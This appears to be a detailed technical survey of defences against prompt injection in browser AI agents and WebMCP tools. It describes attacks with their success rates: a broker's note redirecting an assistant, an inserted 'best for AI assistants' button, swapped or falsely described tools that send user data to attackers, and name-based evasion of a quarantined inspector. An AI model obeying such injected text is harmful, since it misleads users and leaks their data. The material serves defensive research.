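A script that isn't malicious can also display text written by an attacker. Iqbal gives the example of a comparison site that shows quotes from four insurers, each supplied by the insurer's own script. One insurer's script also displays promotional text from brokers. A dishonest broker submits a note asking AI assistants to open that insurer's quote, although the user has asked for a different one. In Iqbal's test, a conventional agent followed the note.

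The broker runs no code on the page and cannot click anything, so here the attacker needs the agent. The comparison site has vetted the insurer, and the insurer's code works as intended, so a check for malicious code would find nothing wrong. A defence that trusts everything in the site's own document would accept the note, while one that tracks which script wrote it could treat it as untrusted. But tracking would fail if the comparison site fetched the brokers' text with its own script, because the text would then appear to be the site's own. Iqbal suggests extending INTACT to mark whatever a script writes after it receives a third party's data, but has not built this.

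The table sets out who is in a position to act against each kind of attacker, using the headphone shop as the site.

| Attacker | The agent's or browser's maker | The shop | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a review or post | Can keep the text from choosing the agent's actions | Can label or remove the text | The user can check a purchase before approving it |
| Advertiser in a frame | Can withhold the frame from the model or treat its text as untrusted | Can insist that advertisements stay in frames | The advertising network can screen what it accepts |
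| Honest script that relays bad text | Can distrust the text, if it knows which script wrote it | Can label the parts of the page where the script writes | The script's supplier can screen the text it relays |
| Compromised script | Can protect other sites, the agent's memory and the user's approvals, but not the facts on the shop's page | Can remove, confine or monitor the script | The supplier can secure its systems and warn its customers |
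| Hostile operator | Can give the same protection as against a compromised script | Is the attacker | The user can leave the site off any trusted list, or shop elsewhere |

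## Can an agent tell who wrote each part of a page?

Browsers don't record who wrote each part of a page. To find out, an agent's harness has to monitor scripts as they run or use another source. Iqbal's defence, INTACT, traces each change to the script that made it, and finds more than twice as much third-party content as the browser's own records show. Other defences rely on labels from the site's operator, a language model's inference or the origin of a frame. These defences would often miss a button that a supplier's script adds to a shop's page.

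### What the browser records

When a script creates a button, the browser adds a DOM node that holds the button's tag, attributes and text, but not the name of the script. The origin doesn't identify the script either, because the browser treats whatever a script in the page writes as the site's own.

Suppose the headphone shop's A/B testing script adds another button below "Add to basket". The new button is labelled "Add to basket (best for AI assistants)", and clicking it also adds the £24 protection plan. The browser treats both buttons as the shop's.

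"Who wrote it" can mean either who composed the words or whose script put them on the page. In an A/B test, the shop's staff may write a new headline and the testing company's script inserts it. A record of scripts would list the testing company, although the words are the shop's. For security, it is usually better to record the script, because whoever controls it could have changed the words. But a defence that treats everything suppliers insert as untrusted will also treat much of what the shop asked for as untrusted.

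### Tracing each change to a script

INTACT runs on an unmodified copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. It would trace the new button as follows:

1. Before the page loads, INTACT installs its own monitoring script in every frame, ahead of the page's scripts.
2. The monitoring script wraps the functions that scripts use to create, insert or change elements. Each wrapped function makes a record and then does its usual job.
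3. When the testing script creates the button, the wrapper reads the call stack, the list of functions that are running and the scripts they came from. The nearest script address on the list identifies the script responsible.
4. INTACT compares the domain in that address with the page's domain. They differ, so it marks the button as third-party.

Some code, such as code that a script generates while running, has no address. INTACT gives this code an artificial address that can be traced to its creator. It also removes any address that page code declares for itself, so that one script can't pose as another. In Iqbal's tests, INTACT correctly attributed all 24 cases with a known author. On real pages, it could not trace 1.6% of the elements that scripts had created or changed, and it treats those as untrusted.

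INTACT stores the results in GenTree, a record of the page that lists who created each element, who changed it and what it can do. A link, for example, can open another page.

Comparing domains causes errors in both directions. The holiday rental site Vrbo serves some of its own files from travel-assets.com, which INTACT counts as a third party. Conversely, INTACT would probably count a supplier's script as the shop's if it runs from the shop's own subdomain, or if developers have built it into the shop's own files, as in the npm compromise of 2025.

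### How much the browser's records miss

In September 2026, Iqbal loaded the landing pages of 1,270 websites, sampled by topic from the 50,000 most popular. The browser's standard attribution identifies an element as third-party only if it is in a third party's frame or loads something, such as an image, from a third party. By that measure, an average of 10% of a page's elements were third-party. With GenTree, the average was 22.7%.

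| Third-party elements | Share that standard attribution missed | Pages with at least one missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7% | 86% |
| Can be clicked | 77.4% | 71.5% |
| Accept typed text | 90.3% | 41.4% |
| Submit forms | 92.2% | 27.6% |

Standard attribution does worst on the elements an agent is most likely to use. Most of the elements it missed were created by third-party scripts inside the site's own document, and the rest were the site's own elements that a third party had changed. Attaching an event handler counts as a change, so an analytics tag that listens for clicks on the shop's button can cause the button to be counted as third-party even though it looks the same. The figures measure how widely third-party scripts affect pages, not just how much text they write.

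In the design Parker describes, Chrome's agent can leave out frames that are irrelevant to the task. But on the average page in Iqbal's crawl, only 26.4% of third-party elements were inside frames. The rest were in the site's own document, so a rule based on the frame's origin treats them as the site's content.

### Planning one element at a time

Knowing who wrote an element doesn't stop its text from influencing what the agent does elsewhere on the page. INTACT therefore shows the model one element at a time, a method Iqbal calls virtual isolation.

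INTACT first splits the page's markup into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and the model picks the chunk where it can best do the task. INTACT then goes through the elements in that chunk in order. For each one, it gives the model the user's request, the element's own markup, a log of the actions planned so far, and a note on whether the element is in a form. The log contains no text from other elements.

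In one of Iqbal's examples, an agent searches for paper towels on the site of Sam's Club, an American retailer. When the model reaches a button labelled "Search", the log shows that the plan already includes typing into a box two elements back, in the same form. This is enough information for the model to choose a click. INTACT's code then attaches the click to the button, so the model can't direct it anywhere else.

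Before carrying out a step, the harness checks that the element supports the action, and it asks the user for consent if a third party created or changed the element. A note with instructions for assistants to click some other button therefore has very little effect. At worst, the model proposes clicking the note itself, and the harness rejects that because the note isn't clickable.

Isolation also protects data. In another example, a payment company adds a hidden box to its card form for the names of the items in the customer's basket. A conventional planner fills in the box, but INTACT's planner can't, because the call it uses to decide what to do with the box never includes the basket. The agent still needs the user's consent to enter the card details, since the form belongs to a third party.

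The same restriction can withhold facts that the task needs. Iqbal acknowledges that the planner can't compare values across elements. The user who wants headphones for less than £80 needs the decision about the "Add to basket" button to depend on the price, but the call about the button doesn't include the price. As described, INTACT could not apply the £80 limit by itself, whether the page showed £95 or a false £79.

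### Testing INTACT with an obedient model

Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 pages from the crawl and compared INTACT with a conventional planner that reads the whole page in a single call. Both planners used gpt-6-luna, which was told to obey any injected instructions. The test therefore measures what each design allows once the model follows an attacker's instructions, not how easily an attacker can make it do so.

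The conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and each of these led at most to a request for the user's consent.

About half the attacks told the agent to click something elsewhere on the page. INTACT's planner proposed a click in eight of these 545 cases, always on the attacker's own note. The other 546 attacks presented the attacker's own text box or button and asked the agent to type in data from the page. INTACT's planner never copied the data, while the conventional planner did so 345 times. But INTACT's planner did propose using the attacker's text box or button in 132 cases, usually by clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form.

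Bait in the site's own document worked about 44% of the time, compared with 5% for bait in a frame. The extra button added by the testing script would be in the shop's own document and would look relevant to the task. Isolation gives the model little reason to reject it, so the outcome would depend on how the user answered the consent request.

Users might take these consent requests seriously if they are rare. On the same pages without attacks, INTACT's plans would have needed consent in only 112 of the 1,091 tasks. Just over half of those involved a cookie dialog from a company such as OneTrust. However, the tasks used landing pages. Checkouts with a payment company's form would probably produce more requests.

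### What INTACT costs

Iqbal reports that isolation disrupts 40 of the 1,091 tasks (3.7%). In those cases, a language model judged the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's plan unsuitable. The same model had written the plans, and Iqbal did not execute any of them. For 480 tasks, the model was uncertain about at least one of the two plans. The 40 disruptions would be 6.5% of the other 611 tasks, so the true rate may well be higher than 3.7%.

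INTACT is also slow. Its median plan took 83 seconds and 55 calls to the model, compared with 2.5 seconds and one call for the conventional planner, though it cost less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce the median to 12.5 seconds, but has not built this version. An 83-second plan gives scripts much longer to change a page than the 5 to 15 seconds an ordinary agent spends reasoning. INTACT acts on a particular element, so a shifted layout shouldn't redirect its click, but a price on the page could change while it plans.

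A hostile script could also alter the monitoring script, since both run in the page. The monitoring script adds an attribute to each element it records, so a page's scripts could presumably recognise an agent that uses INTACT by looking for that attribute.

Iqbal suggests building the monitoring into the browser, as some earlier research systems did. One of them, AdGraph, added little to page-loading time. Another, VisibleV8, was easy to maintain across ten versions of Chrome. INTACT would still need to be extended to cover shadow roots, which are separate parts of the DOM that hold some components' contents, and messages between frames.

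### Labels from the site's operator

A site's operator knows where its pages show customers' reviews, so an agent could rely on the operator to label them. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes an HTML attribute for these labels. The paper's system, UCM, replaces each labelled part with a placeholder before the agent sees the page.

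If the agent needs something from a hidden review, it sends a question to a quarantined model, which reads the review but can't act. The answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a short list, so instructions written in the review can't reach the agent. If a task needs free text, the user has to approve that text first.

On ten purpose-built websites, agents with UCM completed about as many tasks as undefended agents, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Nikolić and colleagues also tested UCM on a copy of the software-development site GitLab, using strengthened attacks from WASP, a collection of prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against one with UCM.

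When the researchers deliberately left the part containing the attack unlabelled, the attack's success rate rose to 6%, which shows that UCM's guarantee depends on every label being right. Iqbal points out that this rate is close to the 8% for a defence that only warns the model in its prompt. The margins of error are nearly as large as the rates, so the comparison doesn't show which defence is safer.

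Even with correct labels, hidden text can cause a false answer. In one example, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent asks the quarantined model whether a hidden project name is "dotfiles", and an attacker's project name makes the model answer yes. The agent then invites the colleague to the attacker's project.

SPIDES also uses operators' labels, but it tracks where information goes after the agent has read it. Each element has an integrity label I, either trusted or untrusted, and a set R of parties allowed to read it. The agent's context has its own labels, I꜀ and R꜀, which start as trusted and readable by everyone. SPIDES hides an element when

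(I꜀ = trusted and I = untrusted) or R꜀ ⊄ R.

The symbol ⊄ means that some party in R꜀ isn't in R. The integrity condition hides a customer's review while the agent's context is still trusted. The condition on readers hides a saved card number from an agent whose context is public.

The agent can ask to see a hidden element, but its context then takes on that element's restrictions. For example, after reading a review, the agent needs the user's approval for any click on a trusted site, because the click might place an order. Because SPIDES can't predict what the agent's own code would do in the page, it always blocks tools that let the agent run such code.

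To reduce the work for operators, SPIDES gives an unlabelled element the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. If there is none, it treats the element as trusted and public. This default applies only to sites on the user's trusted list.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed network of 28 mock websites, using 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five models. Whenever an injected instruction reached the agent's model, the researchers replaced the model's actions with ones the attacker wanted.

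| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, by model |
|---|---|
| SPIDES | 0% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% |

SOPGuard did badly partly because it checks only transfers between origins, and nearly half the attacks stayed within a single origin. UCM stopped every injected instruction, but 43% to 63% of the attacks that planted false data got past it. None of MicroNet's attacks came from a supplier's script in a trusted page, so the 0% figure doesn't cover that case.

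SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 it did better than an undefended agent, because hiding passwords and phishing messages from the main model prevented some refusals. It asked the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task. The researchers assumed that the user always answered these requests correctly, but real users will sometimes make mistakes.

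Iqbal objects that operators can't label everything, because suppliers' scripts add elements at runtime and operators don't always know which ones. The objection is weaker for a chat widget that always appears in the same corner, since the operator can label the corner. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules for each of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. But a testing script may write anywhere on the page. UCM checks for new elements, but it hides them only if they carry a label.

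### Labels from a language model

Most sites have no such labels, so Prismata tries to infer them. It uses a language model to classify each part of a page as written by the site's developers, its users, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outside party such as an advertiser. But the text it classifies could contain an injection aimed at the model.

Prismata reveals the page to a model in layers. The model labels an outer container before it receives the contents, using clues such as a "Reviews" heading or a class name like "review-card". Nothing inside can then receive a more trusted label than the container's. Villa, Tan and colleagues adapted this rule from the Biba model, a 1977 scheme for protecting data integrity. In a separate check, a model classifies each button or link as relevant or irrelevant to the user's task, given only that element and the elements that contain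 it.

Prismata reduced the average success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. Villa, Tan and colleagues also compared Prismata's filtering with filtering based on an expert's labels on 20 captured pages. For each of six models, the expert's labels allowed more than 93% of the elements the model would have let through. An error could still matter if it let through the attacker's button.

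The same researchers examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages and found that only 0.1% contained something clickable without an earlier clue to the content's source. However, a language model had picked out the untrusted content. If a supplier's script had added a button that looked like the developers' work, the model would probably have counted it as theirs and left it out of the 90,408 pieces.

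UCM can also use inferred labels when an operator provides none. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from a page and had a model label the remaining structure, so that no injection could reach the model. The model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and just over 10% on GitLab. Without the text, the model is even less likely to recognise an inserted button that copies the shop's own markup.

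### Planning without reading the page

Baya's planner never reads the live page, so it can plan without determining who wrote each part. Chow and colleagues first prepare a list of functions for each website, such as searching for products or adding one to the basket. Given a task, a model writes a Python program that calls these functions and tests it with made-up responses. A separate process then runs the program on the real site.

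The site's content can supply values, such as a price, and determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action. If the program fails, the planner receives only error messages from the prepared functions and can try again up to three times. A program may call a model to interpret text, for instance to judge whether a review complains about small ear cups, but that model can't act. Only 11 of 627 programs made such a call.

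Across three models, Baya completed an average of 77.8% of 581 tasks. A conventional agent completed 66.7% with the same functions and 55.1% with only a browser. In WASP tests, injections influenced the conventional agent in 16.2% of runs with the functions and 25.5% with only a browser, but never influenced Baya. However, Baya took an average of 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the agent with only a browser.

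Chow and colleagues wrote the functions by hand for copies of four websites, and someone would have to update the functions whenever a site changed. Baya can't handle a request such as "do whatever my boss's email says", because the email determines the steps. It works well for a purchase under a price limit, because the program can include the limit from the start.

### One inserted button in six systems

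None of these papers tests the extra button that the A/B testing script added to the headphone page, and most exclude hostile scripts of this kind. The table is therefore inferred from each system's published rules. It assumes that the shop is on the user's trusted list, that the shop hasn't labelled that part of the page, and that the script loads from the testing company's domain and doesn't interfere with the defences.

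| System | Source of the label | Treatment of the button | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTACT | The script on the call stack | Third-party | The user must approve a click |
| UCM | The shop | Trusted | The agent may click it |
| SPIDES | The shop | Trusted by default | The agent may click it without approval |
| Prismata | A model's inference | Probably the shop's own, if the markup matches | The agent may click it if it seems relevant |
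| Chrome | The frame's origin | The shop's own | The agent may click it, but should stop before the purchase |
| Baya | None | Not read during planning | The program probably never uses it |

The shop could improve the result in SPIDES by labelling the whole page untrusted and marking only its own parts as trusted. The new button would then inherit the untrusted label. But a hostile script could give its button the trusted label.

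INTACT is the only system in the table that would connect the button with the testing company. It would ask the user the same question about a harmless button from a genuine A/B test, and the user couldn't tell from the company's name alone whether a button was harmless. If the testing script ran from the shop's own subdomain, INTACT wouldn't ask at all.

Baya might also avoid the false price. If its program gets the price directly from the shop's server, the testing script never runs and the program receives £95. Chow and colleagues don't claim this benefit, and it depends on how they implement each function. When a server has no suitable interface, Baya's functions operate the website through an automated browser. In one of the paper's examples, a function reads prices from the displayed page, where the testing script could still change £95 to £79.

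## What changes when a website gives agents tools to call?

Chow and colleagues had to write Baya's functions for each website by hand. WebMCP, a draft browser interface, would let websites supply their own. The headphone shop could offer a tool named "add_to_basket", and an agent would call it with a product code instead of looking for the button. But the browser accepts tools from any script that runs directly in the shop's page, including the chat widget's.

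### How a page offers a tool

WebMCP takes its name from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. An MCP tool usually runs on a server. In the draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, tools run as JavaScript inside the page. The shop's basket tool would work as follows:

1. A script in the page calls a browser function named registerTool. It supplies a description of the tool and the code to run.
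2. The browser adds the tool to the page's list. It refuses if another tool already has that name, or if the name or description is empty.
3. The agent reads the list. Its model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The browser runs the code in the page, and the agent receives whatever the code returns.

The agent doesn't see the code. It sees the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool expects (here, a product code and a quantity). It may also see hints about how to treat the tool. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, Chrome's reference page for developers, list four:

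| Hint | Meaning when true |
|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads information, as a product search does |
| consequentialHint | The tool does something significant or irreversible, such as making a payment |
| untrustedContentHint | The tool's output includes text from outsiders, such as customers' reviews |
| debugging | The tool is for developers, so ordinary agents can ignore it |

All four are false unless the script that registers the tool sets them. Nothing in the draft ensures that they are accurate. Lee and colleagues point out in their paper on WebMCP-Phalanx that a tool can be labeled read-only and still send data elsewhere when it runs.

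Tools would solve the earlier problem of a late-loading advertisement moving a button just as an agent clicks it, because the agent calls a tool by name, regardless of the page's layout. A script may still be able to change which code the name refers to.

### Which scripts may add and remove tools

A browser setting called the "tools" permissions policy controls which scripts can register tools. By default, it allows scripts in the main page and in frames from the same origin, and blocks those in frames from other origins. On the headphone page, the analytics tag, the A/B testing script and the chat script can therefore register tools, but the framed advertisement can't unless the shop lifts the block for its frame.

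If browsers turn WebMCP on for every site, a supplier's script could register a checkout tool on a shop's page even if the shop doesn't use WebMCP itself. The shop could prevent this by setting the policy to allow no tools.

The browser gives the agent each tool's origin, but a tool from the chat script has the shop's origin. In August 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) described WebMCP as available only in "origin-isolated" documents. That requirement keeps a page's origin from changing while its tools exist, but it does not separate the scripts inside the page.

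Scripts can use tools as well as register them. Klepper and Beaufort describe one function that lists a page's tools and another that runs them, and any script of the same origin can call both. A hostile chat script could therefore call the shop's checkout tool, but this adds little to its power because it could already send the same order in the customer's session. It gains more by registering its own tool, because the agent may fill in the inputs with information the script can't read, such as the user's price limit or text from an email.

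A script can make a tool removable by passing in an AbortSignal, a standard object for cancelling operations, when it registers the tool. Triggering the signal removes the tool from the list. In principle only the registering script has access to the signal, but scripts on the same page share an environment. A script that loads early could replace the registration function with its own version and keep a copy of everything the shop's code passes to it.

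### An unfinished standard

WebMCP is still experimental. In June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) invited sites to join an origin trial starting with Chrome 149. An origin trial lets sites that sign up test a feature for a limited time before its general release. Klepper and Beaufort's page still listed the trial when they updated it on 26 November. WebDX's feature-tracking page, *document.modelContext*, showed that no browser had WebMCP on by default in mid-2026. It also listed at least one browser maker's position on WebMCP as negative and Firefox's as unknown.

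The WebMCP draft comes from a Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. According to the April 2026 version, it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one, and its section on security and privacy was empty. By June the group was preparing to hand WebMCP to a Working Group, a more formal body. According to the 25 June minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Mozilla's representative had no strong opinion but thought the move made sense, while Apple's saw the subject as a problem for HTML.

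The group also asked three W3C bodies to review the design's architecture, privacy and security. According to W3C's minutes for 20 August, none had formally responded, and a threat model for WebMCP was still a draft. The researchers who have attacked WebMCP were therefore testing a design that may still change.

### Replacing tools and misdescribing them

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what a compromised third-party script could do with tools. The script runs in an honest site's page and can add tools or tamper with the site's own. The researchers gave agents four tasks:

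- find an article on AI safety and save it to a knowledge base;
- turn a week's sales data into a report and email it to managers;
- apply a coupon to a shopping cart and check out;
- find the installed version of a graphics driver and update it.

Each task required the agent to call three tools in a fixed order. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server.

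| Attack | Average success | Range across models | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a real tool and register a false one under its name | 94% | 82–100% | 18% |
| Register the false tool before the real one | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 59% | 38–78% | 81% |
| Bury the misleading text in a 1,203-word description | 36% | 0–72% | 85% |
| Combine a misleading description with tampering with the tool list | 61% | 35–78% | 85% |

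The first two attacks don't need to persuade the agent, because it chooses the right tool by name and gets the attacker's code. Better models are therefore unlikely to help. Both attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the same as against newer models.

The second attack exploits the browser's refusal to register two tools with the same name. If a script registers "checkout" first, the browser rejects the shop's own "checkout" tool. The shop's code then receives an error, so a shop that monitors such errors may notice the attack.

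The two attacks that rely only on a misleading description leave the real tools unchanged and add another that seems part of the job. Its description might present it as an audit step that company policy requires before any email goes out. In the sales task, an agent that believes this sends the figures to the attacker, then writes and sends the report as asked. The user gets the report and has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

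Claude ignored the very long description in all 40 of its runs, while Gemini was fooled by it 72% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude may have ignored it because of the padding, which was boilerplate about compliance standards.

The low completion rates for replaced tools offer limited reassurance, because the false tools failed to do the job and the agent got stuck at the first step. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew what the real tool returned could imitate its reply and let the task continue. A false checkout tool could also copy the customer's details and then pass the order on to the shop.

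### When a swap has to happen

Replacing a tool worked only if the script acted early. Lee and colleagues tried the swap at four moments:

| Moment of the swap | Success |
|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | 100% |
| After it reads the tool list, before it chooses a tool | 0% |
| After it chooses, before the call goes out | 0% |
| After the first call | 0% |

The paper concludes that the false tool must be in place before the agent first uses the real one. The results suggest an even earlier deadline, since the two middle swaps also came before first use and failed every time. In this testbed, the agent seems to have been safe from swaps once it had read the tool list. That would make the gap between check and use less of a concern, but it is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the script waited for a trigger during the session before replacing the tool and still succeeded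 94% of the time. The paper doesn't fully explain the difference.

The result may not apply to other agents either. At the June meeting, a participant explained that Gemini in Chrome resends the full set of tools to the model at every planning turn. An agent that refreshes its list this way might pick up a false checkout tool after it has used the real basket tool.

A script that loads with the page can usually meet the early deadline. The A/B testing script on the headphone page, for example, usually runs before an agent has looked at anything, because it is designed to change the page before visitors see it.

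Misleading descriptions also worked better early, though there was no sharp cutoff after which they failed. The plain version succeeded 82% of the time when the tool appeared before the agent had received any sensitive data, 62% when it appeared afterwards, and 28% when it appeared just before the final step.

### Names, hints and a stand-in browser

Lee and colleagues also tested which part of a tool's definition misleads the model. On a single task, they named a hostile tool "audit_logger" and changed one field at a time. On average, a misleading description alone succeeded 93% of the time, and the read-only hint alone succeeded 87% of the time.

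The evidence for that is weak. The harmless-looking comparison tool, which no agent called, had a different name, "diagnostic_probe", so the test can't separate the effect of the read-only hint from the effect of the name. Relying on the hint with other tool names succeeded only 6% of the time across all four tasks.

Names do seem to matter. A tool with a bland name and a bland description never succeeded, while one with a plausible business name succeeded 39% of the time. (Even here the name may not deserve all the credit, because the example of this attack in the paper also has a mild warning in its description.)

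All these figures come from tests in which the pages used a polyfill to imitate WebMCP and the agent ran as a separate program outside the browser's full security model. Chrome's own version of WebMCP may resist some of the attacks. The high success rates for misleading descriptions depend less on the browser, because the weakness is in how the model processes text.

Two simple defences together reduced the success rate of every attack in the table to 0%, even though agents still called the hostile tool in most attempts. One refused to let a tool take a name that already belonged to a tool from a different origin, and the other limited the data that third-party tools could receive. But the testbed simulated the origins. On a real page, the shop's script and the chat script share one origin, so neither defence could distinguish them without additional support.

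### Giving each tool an owner

WebMCP-Phalanx, which the same team published in August 2026, instead uses a secret credential to protect tools from removal and replacement. The browser layer gives the credential to the script that registers a tool, and any script that tries to remove or overwrite the tool must present it. In tests, a hostile script's successful attempts fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

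A second layer screens for misleading text. As in UCM, a quarantined model reads the suspicious text, and only text that passes inspection reaches the privileged model that calls tools. Lee and colleagues compared this layer with simpler defenses, using 80 attacks hidden in tools' descriptions and 80 in the text that tools return.

| Defence | Successes in descriptions | Successes in returned text |
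|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels from the browser layer | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| A fixed rule that strips the text out | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Inspection by the quarantined model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In the last two successes, the agent called the hostile tool because of its name, before the quarantined model had any text to inspect. The fixed rule is even more vulnerable to this. With the description removed, attacks still succeeded 70% of the time when the tool's name sounded like an essential step, but never when it sounded irrelevant.

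The inspection doesn't seem to stop agents from doing their work. They completed 56 of 80 tasks with it, compared with 61 of 80 when nobody attacked, a difference that chance could easily explain. Undefended agents under attack completed 66. Some of them got further through the checkout than they otherwise would have because they called a hostile tool with a fitting name.

A hostile tool's output can still influence an agent after the tool is removed. In another test, a tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Deleting the tool during the move reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instructions were still in the agent's context. When the system also withdrew trust from everything the tool had returned, the rate fell to zero.

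These results are for fixed attacks. Lee and colleagues also modelled an attacker who knew the quarantined model's instructions and could see which attempts worked. This attacker got 15 of 16 description attacks through, usually after one rewrite, by moving the persuasive wording from the description into the tool's name. Making the agent wait until the system has checked every tool, including its name, might prevent this, but the researchers have not built this check.

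### What ownership can't show

The trust labels made almost no difference on their own, because the browser gives a valid credential to every script that registers a tool. A malicious partner's script would get one just as the shop's own script would. A valid credential proves only that whoever is changing a tool holds the one issued when the tool was registered, not who they are or whether they are honest.

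Ownership stops the chat script from removing the shop's tools, but it can also protect a false tool. If the chat script registers "checkout" before the shop does, the chat script owns the name and the shop can't remove the tool.

Lee and colleagues argue that code in the page can't solve this. A script can try to identify another by examining the call stack, as INTACT does, but a hostile script running in the same origin can fake that information. They want the browser to record which script registered each tool. They also want sites to declare which scripts they trust to offer tools, because a browser can detect that the shop loaded the chat script but not whether the shop meant it to handle orders. Neither proposal has been tested.

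Such a declaration would be useful even without perfect security. If the shop listed only its own code, the browser would reject a checkout tool offered by an analytics tag. The declaration would help much less if an attacker compromised a supplier that the shop had good reason to list. If the shop let the chat company offer a "contact_support" tool and an attacker took over the chat company's servers, the browser would still correctly report that the tool came from an approved script.

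### What the standards group decided

The group behind WebMCP has discussed hostile tools since at least November 2025, when Victor Huang of Microsoft presented the risks. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025) assumed that an agent might have the user's identity, payment details and information from several websites, and warned of instructions hidden in tools' descriptions and output. The minutes of 11 December, in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), also cover attacks through a tool's inputs, which target the website rather than the agent. Johann Hofmann of Google wanted to leave those attacks out of the threat model.

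An early version of WebMCP had a function called provideContext that let one script overwrite tools another had registered, a problem raised in issue 101. Kostiainen (2026), the group's chair, put "malicious overwrites" on the agenda for 5 March, and the group resolved that day to drop the function, according to W3C's minutes. At the same meeting, it gave agents other than the browser's own the ability to list and run tools, which is why scripts in a page can now do both.

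Two weeks later, W3C's minutes for 19 March recorded a broader principle from the same discussion, that only whoever registered a tool should be able to remove it. The group first chose a removal function that required the caller to supply the tool's matching definition, but the April draft uses the AbortSignal instead. The principle is sound, but the Phalanx tests suggest that the AbortSignal doesn't fully enforce it. In those tests, which used a stand-in based on the 17 June draft, without the credential, hostile scripts removed other scripts' tools every time.

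Also at the March meeting, Hofmann objected to letting framed documents register tools freely, because an advertiser could offer one that claimed to be "the real checkout tool". Dominic Farolino replied that the surrounding page should have to opt in. Hofmann thought the framed site should have to consent too, since a bank whose site appears in a frame might not want the surrounding page to exploit the bank's tools.

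They returned to the question on 16 April under issue 159, "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context". According to W3C's minutes, they discussed protecting a framed site's tools from the page around it, not the chat script problem that the title suggests. Hofmann feared that a page could persuade the agent to misuse a framed bank's tools, without calling them itself. Farolino countered that a page that can trick the user can already do the same. Hofmann asked why the group shouldn't choose safe defaults anyway, and others worried that developers would copy unsafe examples from the web.

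The group settled on two controls, which Chrome now has. The "tools" policy keeps an advertiser's frame from registering tools unless the shop permits it. The exposedTo setting, which a script can give when it registers a tool, lists the other origins that may see and run the tool; if the script omits it, no other origin can. Together the controls work well against the advertiser's frame, but they don't restrict the chat script, because both work by origin and the chat script runs in the shop's own origin.

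In June the group considered letting scripts edit a registered tool in place. It agreed only to sketch a way to update the parts that models don't see, and put off support for editing descriptions and schemas until someone showed a need for it. A script that wants to change what an agent reads about a tool must still remove the tool and register it again.

### How Chrome divides the work

Chrome has published separate security advice for websites and agent developers. The page for websites is mostly about describing their tools accurately (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The page for agent developers starts from the position that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, so the software around it needs its own checks (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

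| Risk | The site's part | The agent developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns customers' reviews | Set untrustedContentHint | Mark the text as data for the model, and scan it for injections |
| A tool spends money or can't be undone | Set consequentialHint | Ask the user to confirm |
| Another website misuses a tool | Name only trusted origins in exposedTo | Keep the agent to origins the task needs |
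| Long text overloads the model | Keep a description to 500 characters and an output to 1,500 | Reject outputs above a set limit |
| A tool's definition hides instructions | No specific advice | Scan definitions, and have a second model compare each call with the user's request |

This division of responsibility makes sense for an honest site. The shop knows which of its tools return reviews, and the agent's developer decides what the agent does with that information. It works badly if the chat script registers the tool, because an attacker who controls the script then provides the information expected from the site. For a fake checkout tool, the attacker would leave out consequentialHint and might set readOnlyHint. Chrome advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise, but here the attacker writes both.

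The agent developer's checks hold up better, though not all of them do. The second model compares the tool's name and inputs with what the user asked for. Checking the name may not help much, because a well-chosen name got past the inspection in Phalanx. Checking the inputs is more promising. Chrome recommends that agents pass on personal data only when a tool strictly needs it, which would at least limit what a false audit tool could collect. A length limit would help against the 1,203-word description if the agent rejected the whole tool. Cutting the text off at 500 characters might not help, because the attackers put their instruction in roughly the first 40 words.

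The advice to websites doesn't mention other scripts on the same page. It says that, by default, "other websites or cross-origin iframes" can't observe or interact with a site's tools. That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody else can. Chrome does acknowledge a similar problem with browser extensions. Search Engine Journal quotes it as saying that they can manipulate a page with their own JavaScript "even without WebMCP". The chat script can also manipulate the page with its own JavaScript, without using WebMCP.

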